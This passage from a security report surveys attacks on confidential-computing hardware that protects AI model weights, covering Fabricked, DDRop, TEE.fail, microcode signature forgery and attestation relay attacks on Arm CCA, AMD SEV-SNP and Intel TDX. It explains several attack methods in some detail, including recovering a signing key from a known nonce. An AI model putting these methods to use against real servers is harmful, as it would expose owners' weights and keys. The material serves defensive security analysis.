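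The damage is probably small, because the altered image fails its signature check and the machine stops booting before any realm exists to hold weights. However, a loader that decrypts secret firmware could expose that firmware. Another 2026 advisory, TFV-14, concerns a faulty range check in the boot ROM's firmware update code. Both flaws were in code that Yang and colleagues left out because it finishes running once the machine has booted.

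Chip makers can also introduce security flaws when they adapt firmware to their products. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* describes one in chips with Arm cores that AMD sells for purposes other than servers. The TF-A firmware on those chips did not check whether a request came from the secure or the normal world, which could give normal software access to secure memory. The 2026 proof covers TF-A's standard services, so it might not reveal a mistake like this in one company's version.

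TF-RMM doesn't seem to have published any security advisories, but that is weak evidence that it is secure. In June 2025, Wang told the project that he thought he had found several vulnerabilities and asked where to send them (*How to report vulnerabilities*, 2025). A developer gave him a private address and explained that the project had no official process yet because it didn't expect anyone to be using TF-RMM in real products. Five months later, Microsoft announced live servers with Arm CCA, but it is unclear whether they use TF-RMM.

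TF-RMM's developers fix some problems without publishing an advisory. Their release notes list corrections to the checks on the host's commands and the addition of missing barriers to the library that manages translation tables. The 2026 proof can't detect a missing barrier. It's unclear from the notes whether a host could have exploited either problem.

### How Fabricked disabled AMD's protection table

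*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) is the most complete demonstration of what boot firmware can do to a confidential virtual machine. It showed that a host could stop AMD's SEV-SNP protection from being set up while the server reported that everything was normal.

SEV-SNP relies on the reverse map table, which, like Arm's granule protection table, sits in ordinary memory. AMD's security processor, the PSP, fills in the table when the host turns on SEV-SNP. The PSP's writes reach memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The fabric has one set of routing rules for memory and another for devices.

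The PSP sets the memory rules, and the researchers couldn't change them. The motherboard's firmware, UEFI, sets the device rules because the board's manufacturer knows which devices are on it. AMD excludes this firmware from what a customer has to trust. When it finishes, the firmware is supposed to send the PSP a request to lock the rules. The researchers installed firmware that never sent the request, and SEV-SNP still turned on because the PSP didn't check that the rules were locked.

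This alone would have been harmless, since SEV-SNP doesn't depend on any device addresses for its security. But the fabric checked the device rules first for requests from the PSP, even requests for memory. The host could therefore create a device rule that covered the table's addresses and led nowhere. The fabric then discarded the PSP's writes to the table, but the PSP still reported success.

The table's memory still contained whatever the host had put there beforehand. The table protects its own pages, so the host could leave entries that let it keep editing the table. The host could then give itself permission to overwrite any page of a confidential virtual machine, or any page the PSP uses to manage one.

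Overwriting an encrypted page doesn't reveal what was in it, so the researchers used a debugging feature to read the memory. The PSP will decrypt a virtual machine's memory for the host if a particular bit is set. Attestation reveals the bit, so a customer would normally refuse such a machine. The researchers waited until after attestation and then overwrote the encrypted block that contains the bit. The new block decrypts to what is effectively random data, so the bit has a one in two chance of being set, and the expected number of attempts is:

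1 ÷ ½ = 2.

The 1,006 trials averaged 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. On the example server, a host could wait until all 140 GB of weights were in private memory and then have the PSP decrypt them.

The researchers also forged attestation by copying the stored measurement of a genuine virtual machine over that of an altered one. The PSP then signed a report that described the altered machine as genuine. A company that relied on this report would send its decryption key to software that the host had written. The forgery worked every time. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) gives this 100% success rate for the whole technique, but the debugging attack often needs several attempts. The extra attempts make little practical difference because the virtual machine can't detect the failures.

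The attack requires control of the host and the motherboard firmware but no physical access. Schlüter and colleagues tested it on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and had no suitable boards for testing older generations. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. This restriction wouldn't stop a hostile cloud provider that designs its own boards, and SEV-SNP doesn't check whether a board has it.

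AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. Its summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but it also lists new firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. The score is based on an effect on integrity and none on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads a virtual machine's memory. A model's owner should treat the flaw as more serious than a 5.9.

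AMD attributes the flaw to the missing check for the lock. It doesn't mention the unexpected routing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the routing was a hardware fault. They warn that checking the lock isn't enough, because the firmware could create a harmful rule before locking it, so the PSP has to examine the rules again afterwards.

The interconnect has since had other security flaws. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the processor, such as the power controller, and so made the PSP write values the attacker chose. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed another set of registers without a proper lock, which might let an administrator run code on the PSP itself.

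### Could the same thing happen on an Arm server?

On an Arm server, the root monitor fills in the protection table, as the PSP does on AMD. The counterpart of AMD's motherboard firmware is whichever component sets up the memory and the interconnect, which may be a controller, an early loader or the root monitor. Unlike AMD, Arm counts any component that could affect a realm's security as trusted, so its firmware must be signed and measured.

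Arm also requires that only the root monitor have direct access to the hardware that protects realms, and that the host's firmware not start until the root monitor is ready. If less trusted firmware can adjust settings such as power or clock speed, the hardware must allow only stable values. A chip that follows these rules shouldn't let the host reroute the root monitor's writes.

One possible weakness is that Arm lets chip makers leave the setup of external memory to firmware in the secure world or even the normal world, and doesn't specify how the root monitor should check the result. Someone would need to examine each chip to find out whether its firmware could misdirect memory requests.

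Even if the root monitor's writes were lost, the host would probably find it harder to exploit this. Arm requires a separate encryption key for each world, so anything the host had left in the table's memory should turn into random data when the hardware reads it as root memory. Arm also requires error detection for the table. The system would probably crash rather than use a table the host had chosen, but nobody seems to have tested this. Schlüter and colleagues had no Arm hardware with realms and drew no conclusion, except that a fully signed boot chain should keep out malicious code.

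A firmware signature doesn't help if the attacker is the signer. Microsoft designs the Cobalt 200 chip and runs the cloud that uses it. If Microsoft also signs the chip's firmware, a customer who wants protection from Microsoft would need someone independent to examine that firmware.

### When the processor itself changes

AMD and Intel can patch their processors' built-in instructions, or microcode. The host loads the patch when the machine starts, and the processor checks the manufacturer's signature. In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed that they could forge this signature for AMD processors from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4 (CVE-2024-56161).

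A signature covers a short fingerprint of the data, so it is safe only if nobody can produce other data with the same fingerprint. AMD computed the fingerprint with CMAC, a function designed for use with a secret key. But AMD used the same key across several processor generations, and that key was an example printed in a public standard. Anyone who knew it could construct false data that passed the check.

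To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. A virtual machine that relied on that instruction alone would create encryption keys that the host could guess. More elaborate microcode could undermine the isolation directly. This could not be detected through any proof about firmware, because the instructions would no longer behave as they must for the proof to hold. AMD released new microcode, along with PSP firmware that lets customers check for the fix. The workarounds for Arm's processor flaws described earlier are part of the root monitor instead, so the signature on that firmware protects them.

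A host may be able to change how a processor behaves without forged microcode. *StackWarp*, published by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues in January 2026, describes an attack on the stack engine in AMD's Zen processors. A program's stack holds temporary data and the addresses the program will return to, and the stack engine tracks the stack pointer, which marks the top of the stack. By interfering with the engine, the researchers could move the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, making the program use the wrong data or continue from the wrong place. They describe this as a complete break of SEV-SNP's integrity, achieved entirely in software.

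### What outside reviews found in Intel's TDX module

Intel has let other companies review the TDX module, its counterpart to the RMM. Google Project Zero (2023) reviewed version 1.0 before its release and reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities. A report by Microsoft and Intel on version 1.5 lists at least six more.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes another review of version 1.5, which Google and Intel carried out over five months in 2025. They concentrated on two newer features: live migration, which moves a running confidential virtual machine to another server, and partitioning, which lets a confidential virtual machine contain smaller ones. According to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026), the review found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses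 or possible improvements.

Google judged that the worst flaw would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX", according to CRN's *Intel*, a news report on the review. On an affected server, the host could presumably have copied a model's weights. In February 2026, Intel (2026) released updates with an advisory that it rated high in severity. One of the flaws could let a hypervisor gain privileges through a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the order of two events.

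Google found few problems when it reran the two automatic code analysers it had used in 2023. The team also read the code by hand and used language models to look for bugs. The code had already been through two expert reviews and still contained a flaw that could defeat its purpose, which is some evidence for the value of a proof. The flaw also suggests where to look for trouble in the RMM, since TF-RMM's planes resemble TDX partitioning and came after the version that Yang and colleagues verified.

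### Why a patched flaw can stay usable

A firmware fix protects a model only if the server runs the fixed version, and the host decides what to install. A hostile host can keep the old firmware. It can also install the new version and later go back, because the manufacturer's signature on the old one remains valid.

Rollback protection is meant to stop the host from loading older firmware. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and the boot code refuses any firmware below it. Arm recommends this but doesn't require it. If the number goes up as soon as an update is installed and the update turns out to be faulty, the operator can't return to the version that worked. Arm suggests that a chip maker could wait for a set number of successful starts before raising the number, but the host can still load the older firmware during that time.

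Rollback protection also does nothing about a host that never installs the update. The model's owner has to refuse old versions, which attestation makes possible by reporting the firmware's version. For Fabricked, AMD gives these minimum values:

| Server processors | Fixed firmware released | Lowest SNP version to accept |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 29, with an extra indicator for the fix |
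| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

If a company still accepts version 4 on a Zen 5 server, a host could deliberately run that version, forge the virtual machine's measurement and receive the key to the weights, even months after AMD fixed the flaw. Requiring version 5 should stop the attack, because the forgery that the researchers demonstrated replaces the measurement but not the PSP's version number.

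AMD published the flaw on 14 April 2026, about four months after the last of these releases. Such delays give cloud providers time to install a fix before attackers learn of it. But Schlüter and colleagues point out that in confidential computing the provider may be the attacker, and it has to hear about the flaw before its customers do. An owner can reduce this risk by raising the minimum version whenever new firmware comes out, without waiting for an explanation, but then can't use any server that the provider hasn't updated yet.

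Updates can also change the firmware under a running realm. On Arm, replacing the root monitor requires a full reset, which removes every realm. But version 0.9.0 of TF-RMM adds live activation, which can replace the RMM without a restart. This lets a provider fix a flaw quickly without making a model server reload its 140 GB of weights, but the RMM protecting those weights may then not be the one the company checked before sending the key. According to Arm's 2021 security model, there is no reliable way to tell the users of existing realms about such a change, so the first attestation has to reveal that live updates are possible.

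Live activation also complicates future proofs, because the existing ones assume that the RMM's records are correct at start-up. After a live update, the new RMM takes over the old version's records of who owns each granule. If a bug in the old version had recorded one granule twice, the new version would start with that mistake, and a proof of the new code would not rule that out.

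## What can someone with access to the memory modules do?

A technician who opens a server can reach the wires between the processor and its memory modules. The RMM and the root monitor don't control those wires, and the proofs don't cover them, so a model's owner depends on memory encryption to protect the data there. On large servers, this encryption hides the data, but it lets an attacker recognise repeated values and put old ones back.

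### Why server makers gave up freshness

Intel's first version of SGX, designed for PCs, guaranteed freshness as well as secrecy. Such designs keep a version number for each block of memory and raise it with every write (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024, *Toleo*). Most of these numbers don't fit on the chip and sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could put back an old number together with the old data. To prevent this, the processor builds a Merkle tree, in which each node contains a check on several nodes below it, and keeps the top node on the chip.

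Suppose a server did this for the example model, with an 8-byte version number for every 64-byte block and eight entries in each node of the tree:

140 GB ÷ 64 bytes ≈ 2.2 billion blocks

2.2 billion × 8 bytes ≈ 17.5 GB of version numbers

The tree would have 11 levels, so in the worst case the processor would need ten extra reads to check one block of 32 weights. Caching the nodes would avoid many of these reads but wouldn't save the 17.5 GB.

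Intel dropped the version numbers and the tree when it brought SGX to servers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that this change raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. The old limit would have covered less than 1% of the example model. Neither TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP guarantees freshness either.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Without version numbers, Intel's servers have the weakness that HyperTheft exploited on AMD's: the same 16-byte block at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no setting while someone records the traffic to the memory module. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened:

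| Step | Address | Value written | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 7C 21 |
| 2 | 100 | no | E4 9A |
| 3 | 100 | yes | 7C 21 |
| 4 | 200 | yes | 05 D3 |

The observer sees the addresses and ciphertexts but not the values. Steps 1 and 3 match, so the observer knows the setting has gone back to its first value. If they learn in some other way that step 1 was a "yes", they can read every later value at address 100. Step 4 doesn't help them because the address is different.

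An attacker who can also write to the module could put E4 9A back at address 100 after step 3. The processor would decrypt it to "no" and detect nothing wrong.

### Five attacks in two years

Researchers had tapped a server's memory before. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that the addresses travel unencrypted, so an observer can follow which parts of memory a program uses. Chuang and colleagues put the usual estimate for such equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on SGX often argued that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory. Newer attacks cost far less:

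| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 | about $10 | Forged attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key on Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | about $50 | Reading and writing SGX memory; forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys on SGX and TDX; signing keys taken from a program in SEV-SNP |
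| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Reading TDX memory in its default mode; forged attestation on TDX |

DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of memory module, and current cloud servers use DDR5. Besides access to the memory modules, all five attacks require control of the host's software. A cloud provider already has that control, but someone who broke into the data center would struggle to get it.

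BadRAM, which the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists as a memory aliasing attack, works without an interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the server. The researchers made a module report twice its real size, so that two addresses led to the same memory cells. The host could then use the second address to get around the protection on the first. AMD responded with firmware that checks for this when the server starts.

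Intel's *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes a different defence against aliasing. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one of them to mark blocks that SGX has written. If ordinary software reads a marked block, it gets a fixed value. If SGX reads a block that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack.

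Battering RAM got past start-up checks with an interposer that behaves normally at first. The researchers could then flip a switch so that it redirected protected addresses to locations they controlled, according to The Hacker News (2025). On SGX, where all protected programs share one memory key, they copied a victim's ciphertext into their own program and read it there as plaintext. On SEV-SNP, as Keysight (2025) describes, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a genuine virtual machine and put it back while an altered one was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the altered machine was genuine.

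The WireTap attack read memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built their interposer from second-hand electronics and used it to extract a server's attestation key. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel TDX. Six days later, the group behind WireTap published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both.

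### How one signature gave away Intel's key

Intel's attestation depends on a small program that runs inside SGX and holds the server's Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by watching the program make a single signature.

To sign a message, the program multiplies a publicly known value by a random number k, which it uses only once. To save time, it first fills a small table with multiples of the public value, then works through k a few bits at a time, choosing one table entry for each piece. With 4-bit pieces, there are 16 possible entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 choices. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and used it to recognise each choice, which gave them k.

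The private key d then follows from arithmetic. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, that satisfy

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n),

where h is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. For someone who knows k, the only unknown is d:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n).

The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight modules with 16 channels between them. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system to place the program's data on the channel they were monitoring. They also had to push the data out of the processor's caches, because data read from a cache doesn't travel over the memory wires.

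The same approach worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors despite ciphertext hiding, which only stops software from reading the ciphertext. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its signing code was constant-time.

### How DDRop makes a write disappear

The DDR5 interposer in TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and the researchers had to slow the memory down for the interposer to keep up. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built one that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. DDR5 modules check each command for errors and report any they find over a separate wire. The interposer introduces an error into a write command and blocks the report. The module discards the command, the processor continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old data stays in memory.

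On TDX, DDRop targeted the page tables that Intel's module keeps for each confidential virtual machine. The module fills a new table with empty entries before using it. When DDRop dropped those writes, the table kept entries that the attacker had prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any physical address in the server.

With TDX's default settings, that was enough to corrupt the encrypted control data of a victim's virtual machine and turn on its debugging bit, by the same trial and error as in Fabricked. The hypervisor can request the victim's memory unencrypted, then restore the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation doesn't change.

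TDX also has a stricter setting, cryptographic integrity, which detects tampering by a machine with a different key. It stops the debugging attack, but it doesn't stop attackers from changing the control data of their own virtual machine, because that data uses their own key. The researchers replaced their machine's launch measurement with that of a genuine one, and Intel's module reported it as real.

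The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first active attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP was more limited.

### Could these attacks copy the weights?

The dictionary method is a poor way to steal weights. It works on a signing key because each table entry is one of a few known values. A 16-byte block of the example model holds eight 16-bit weights, which can have

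2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

different combinations. Even if each weight took only 1,000 values, there would be 10²⁴ combinations. The attacker would also need a separate dictionary for each of the model's 8.75 billion blocks, because the ciphertext depends on the address.

A passive observer could still learn a little, such as which blocks of the model had changed if the owner loaded a new version at the same addresses without restarting the virtual machine. Prompts are at greater risk, because the unencrypted addresses can reveal lookups in an embedding table in the processor's memory, much as page faults do. Lee and colleagues note that only reads that miss the caches are visible, so frequent words might not show up every time.

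DDRop's debugging attack is far more serious, because it gives the host everything in the virtual machine's memory. On a GPU server, the owner could erase the processor's copy of the weights after loading them onto the GPU. But the host already has the encrypted weights file, so the owner would also have to erase the file's decryption key, which is usually only 32 bytes long. Even then, the keys for the GPU connection have to stay in memory, and a host that had recorded the encrypted transfer might be able to use them to decrypt the weights later.

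An attestation key may be the most useful thing an attacker can steal. With it, the attacker can make any computer pass as the approved server and receive the decryption key for the weights. The attestation key can come from any machine the company accepts, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the server that runs the model.

The company may find such an attack hard to notice. Intel's system gave the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked its best status, "UpToDate", so a rule that rejected old firmware would not have excluded them. On AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, an attacker may not need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for the chip's attestation keys. With that seed, an attacker could presumably sign attestation reports as if the chip were running the newest firmware while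 it ran something else.

### How TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation

A GPU in confidential mode signs its own report. Chuang and colleagues exploited the way customers combine that report with the one from the confidential virtual machine, without stealing a GPU's key or breaking its encryption. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode, but customers rely on the virtual machine to confirm that their program is using that chip. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers call the virtual machine the "trust anchor" for the GPU.

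With Intel's key, researchers could forge the virtual machine's part of the attestation. They then presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One was a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

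If a company sent the example model to such a machine, the attacker would get all 140 GB of weights. The firewall on the genuine GPU wouldn't protect them because they would never reach that GPU. Better encryption between GPUs or inside their memory wouldn't help either. Preventing the theft requires a link between the two reports that the attacker can't forge, even with the processor's key.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

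Intel and AMD accept that these attacks work but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect integrity or freshness, and that it published these limits in 2021. It therefore did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE number, the usual identifier for a security flaw. Intel takes the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025), which attacks DDR5 memory.

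AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) replies that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could get that access through, for example, a rogue technician or contractor, someone who tampers with the parts before delivery, or a legal order that compels the provider to open a server. One short visit is enough, because the attacker can then control the interposer through software.

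*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant, since nobody can install an interposer without reaching the server. This is a good argument when the attacker is an outsider, and strict procedures may also stop a dishonest employee who works alone. But the guards work for the cloud operator. If a model's owner wants protection from the operator itself, or from a government that can give it orders, the hardware makers have left the most important attacker out of the threats they defend against.

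The argument fails completely when anyone can supply the server. Chuang and colleagues tested several blockchain networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of where the machine is. A service that rents GPUs from strangers to run AI models would have the same problem.

### What Arm requires

No public work has shown any of the five attacks on a realm. DDRop tested Intel and AMD processors, and servers that support realms are still scarce. Arm's requirements give some idea of what an attacker would find.

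The firmware has the strongest protection. Arm (2025) requires the root monitor to keep its code, data and translation tables, along with the top level of the granule protection table, in "shielded memory". This is memory, typically on-chip, with confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against attacks from outside the chip. *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* sets a stricter rule for the open-source version, Trusted Firmware-A, whose root monitor must not keep any data in external memory except the granule protection table. An interposer on a memory module therefore couldn't watch the root monitor or change its code.

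Arm's wording is looser for the RMM, whose code, data and cryptographic material "can" be in shielded memory. The RMM's attestation code signs statements about realms, and an attack like TEE.fail might recover the signing key if a chip maker left it in external memory. An owner who plans to use realms should ask where a particular chip keeps that key.

The weights are in ordinary memory modules, encrypted but with no guarantee of freshness. A slide from Arm (2022) describes realm encryption as "mainly for reboot attacks", in which someone restarts a server with different software and reads what is left in memory. Arm does consider physical observers in places. Its 2025 rules warn that a malicious device might get data of its choice encrypted with a victim's key, and that someone with access to the memory could then compare the ciphertexts. The server therefore has to check which encryption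 context such a device may use.

Dropped writes could undermine several steps that the RMM proofs rely on. For example, when the host reclaims a granule of weights, the RMM fills it with zeros, and the proofs assume the zeros reach memory. If an interposer discarded them, the old ciphertext would remain. On a chip where all realms share one key, the host might then give that granule to a realm it controls and read 2,048 weights. Separate encryption contexts should prevent this, as they should with stale translations.

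The page tables are also exposed. With 4 KB pages and 8 bytes per entry, the lowest level of tables for the example model takes up about 273 MB, probably too much for on-chip memory. Most of the granule protection table can be in external memory too. Arm's error detection would probably catch random data there, but an old entry that the root monitor wrote might pass. Each world's memory is encrypted separately, so an old entry alone shouldn't reveal the weights to the host. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on a chip.

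### What would help

A full repair needs new hardware because the encryption engine is inside the processor. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the engine with a microcode update. Dong and colleagues propose extending freshness to terabytes of memory by using a separate memory device that can do some processing. A processor with freshness would detect the old data used in Battering RAM and DDRop. If it also mixed the version number into the encryption, repeated values would look different each time, which would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail.

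Software can hide some repetition on current servers. TEE.fail suggests putting a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that no 16-byte block repeats, according to a passage a reader quotes under Schneier's post. This would double the example model's weights to 280 GB, so it makes more sense for signing keys and other small secrets. It also doesn't prevent someone from replaying old data, because an old block still decrypts correctly.

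Intel recommends cryptographic integrity to defend against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Model owners should require it on TDX because it would have stopped DDRop's debugging attack, but they can't rely on it to prevent a forged measurement.

Owners can also restrict which machines may receive the weights. Some blockchain services now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Intel suggests a similar check, in which the platform's owner shows which machines it controls. Such a list would stop an attacker from unlocking the model with a key stolen from an unlisted server, but not with one stolen from an approved server.

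## How does the owner know where the weights are going?

The host has only an encrypted file until the company releases the decryption key. The company can't take the key back, so before releasing it, it has to rely on an attestation report. The report has to establish what software a machine is running and that this machine is the one at the other end of the connection. Stolen signing keys and altered boot firmware can make the report wrong about the software. In 2026 researchers showed that, even when every signature is genuine, the company can be connected to a different machine from the one the report describes.

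### From start-up to the decryption key

On Arm, the report is a token in two parts. The platform token describes the chip and its firmware, and the realm token describes one realm. If the company runs its own key service outside the cloud, the release works roughly like this:

1. The host creates the realm and loads the server software. The RMM adds each page to a running hash, and the result when the realm starts is the realm initial measurement.
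2. The server generates a key pair and keeps the private key in the realm's memory. It contacts the key service, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The server computes a 64-byte value called the challenge and asks the RMM for a token that contains it:

   challenge = H(nonce, public key), where H is a hash function.

4. The RMM signs the realm token with the realm attestation key. The platform token carries a signature from the chip's own key and contains a hash of the realm attestation key, which ties the two parts together.
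5. A verifier checks both signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with values that the company has approved.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights key with the server's public key and sends it. Only software that has the private key can use it.

The company shouldn't leave the last two steps to the cloud provider, because whoever runs the verifier and the key service can approve any machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) quotes a related statement by Germany's information security agency, the BSI, that confidential computing doesn't remove a customer's dependence on other services, such as key management.

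### What the token can and can't show

| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The RMM made the token after the key service sent its nonce | Who is at the other end of the connection |
| Realm initial measurement | The software and settings the realm started with | Bugs in that software, and anything it loaded later |
| Extensible measurements | What the realm's software recorded after the start | Anything it didn't record |
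| Personalisation value | A label that distinguishes realms with the same software | Whether the host, which supplies the label, chose the right one |
| Firmware list | The hash, version and signer of the RMM, root monitor and other firmware | Whether anyone has proved that firmware correct |
| Lifecycle state | Whether the chip is secured or open to debugging | Attacks that don't need the debug ports |
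| Instance ID | Which chip signed the token | Where the chip is and who has it |

No field in the attestation report gives the chip's location. The model's owner can recognise a chip by its instance ID, but someone else has to tell the owner which building it is in, and usually only the cloud provider knows. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation holding a machine vouch for it as part of attestation, which helps only if the owner trusts that organisation.

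The token also doesn't show whether the firmware has a proof. To link a server to the proof by Yang and colleagues, the company itself would have to compile version 0.3.0 of TF-RMM with the same compiler and settings, and get the same hash as the one in the token. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Even then, the proof wouldn't cover the compiler's last steps.

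The initial measurement also can't show where data goes later, because attestation covers the code a virtual machine starts with but not the shared channels through which data can leave (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, *Sharing is caring*, 2026). The paper's system, MICA, adds rules about those channels to the RMM and includes the rules in the attestation. An owner could require, for example, that the realm with the weights exchange data only with one approved proxy. MICA makes the trusted computing base 7% larger and start-up 2–4% slower, and attesting three connected realms together took 598 milliseconds. MICA doesn't cover timing channels, and the existing proofs don't cover its changes to the RMM.

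### A formal analysis of attestation

The steps above form a protocol, which can be insecure even if every component works. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, presents mathematical models of attestation on Arm CCA and Intel TDX. The models include the stage before any request arrives, when a machine creates and certifies its signing keys. Earlier work had modelled only the exchange of messages.

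The formal analysis of TDX started from Intel's own list of components that a customer has to trust. With that list, all four tested properties failed, according to *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, a talk on the work (Sardar, 2024). An attacker could alter the evidence, reuse old evidence, learn attestation keys, or pass off one machine as another. With a corrected list, the first three properties held, but authentication still failed, so the verifier couldn't be sure which machine had answered.

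Intel responded by changing its white paper. The finding therefore concerned how much a customer has to trust, and it didn't give anyone a way into a particular server. The study was also the first formal analysis of Arm CCA's attestation, though the failures the researchers single out are Intel's.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Most encrypted internet connections use the TLS protocol. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the two sides agree on a shared secret and the server proves its name with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process, so the client can check the server's software before sending anything.

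Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that two such protocols, including Intel's RA-TLS, replaced the certificate with the report, so the client learns what software a server runs but not whose server it is. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to another genuine machine running the same software. That machine might be in the attacker's own building, with an interposer on its memory.

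A relay attack leaves the genuine server where it is. The client connects to the attacker, who passes the client's nonce to the real server, collects a genuine report and hands it back. The client accepts the report and encrypts its secrets for the attacker. To prevent this, a protocol has to guarantee the following, as Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, put it:

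if a client accepts report e on a connection with secret x, and a server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y.

In a relay there are two connections, so x and y differ.

The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, to test seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake. Four used a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or a value derived from the client's first message. The other three combined these values. None stopped relay attacks. The keys that protect a client's data depend on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, and the server has to send its report before that message exists.

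News reports did not clearly distinguish the two attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the flaw as diversion but then cites the seven tests, which started from a model in which the researchers had already fixed diversion.

How much the attacker needs depends on the method. If the report contains only a nonce, forwarding messages is enough. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker first has to steal the matching private key. The official entry, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, makes that theft a condition and lists physical access, side channels and speculative execution as ways to do it. The entry names only one product, Cocos AI, but the researchers found the same weakness in others:

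| Product | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Acknowledged the attack and changed the design in version 0.9.0 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Archived it in July 2026 |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published advisories in July and August 2026 |
| Privasys's TLS libraries | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed what the report contains, but kept it in the handshake |

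In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Cocos AI's change may not be enough either. Its paper *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes the change as "Level 2" binding, which ties the report to the handshake keys but not to the keys for the client's data. Sardar and colleagues consider only binding to the data keys sufficient.

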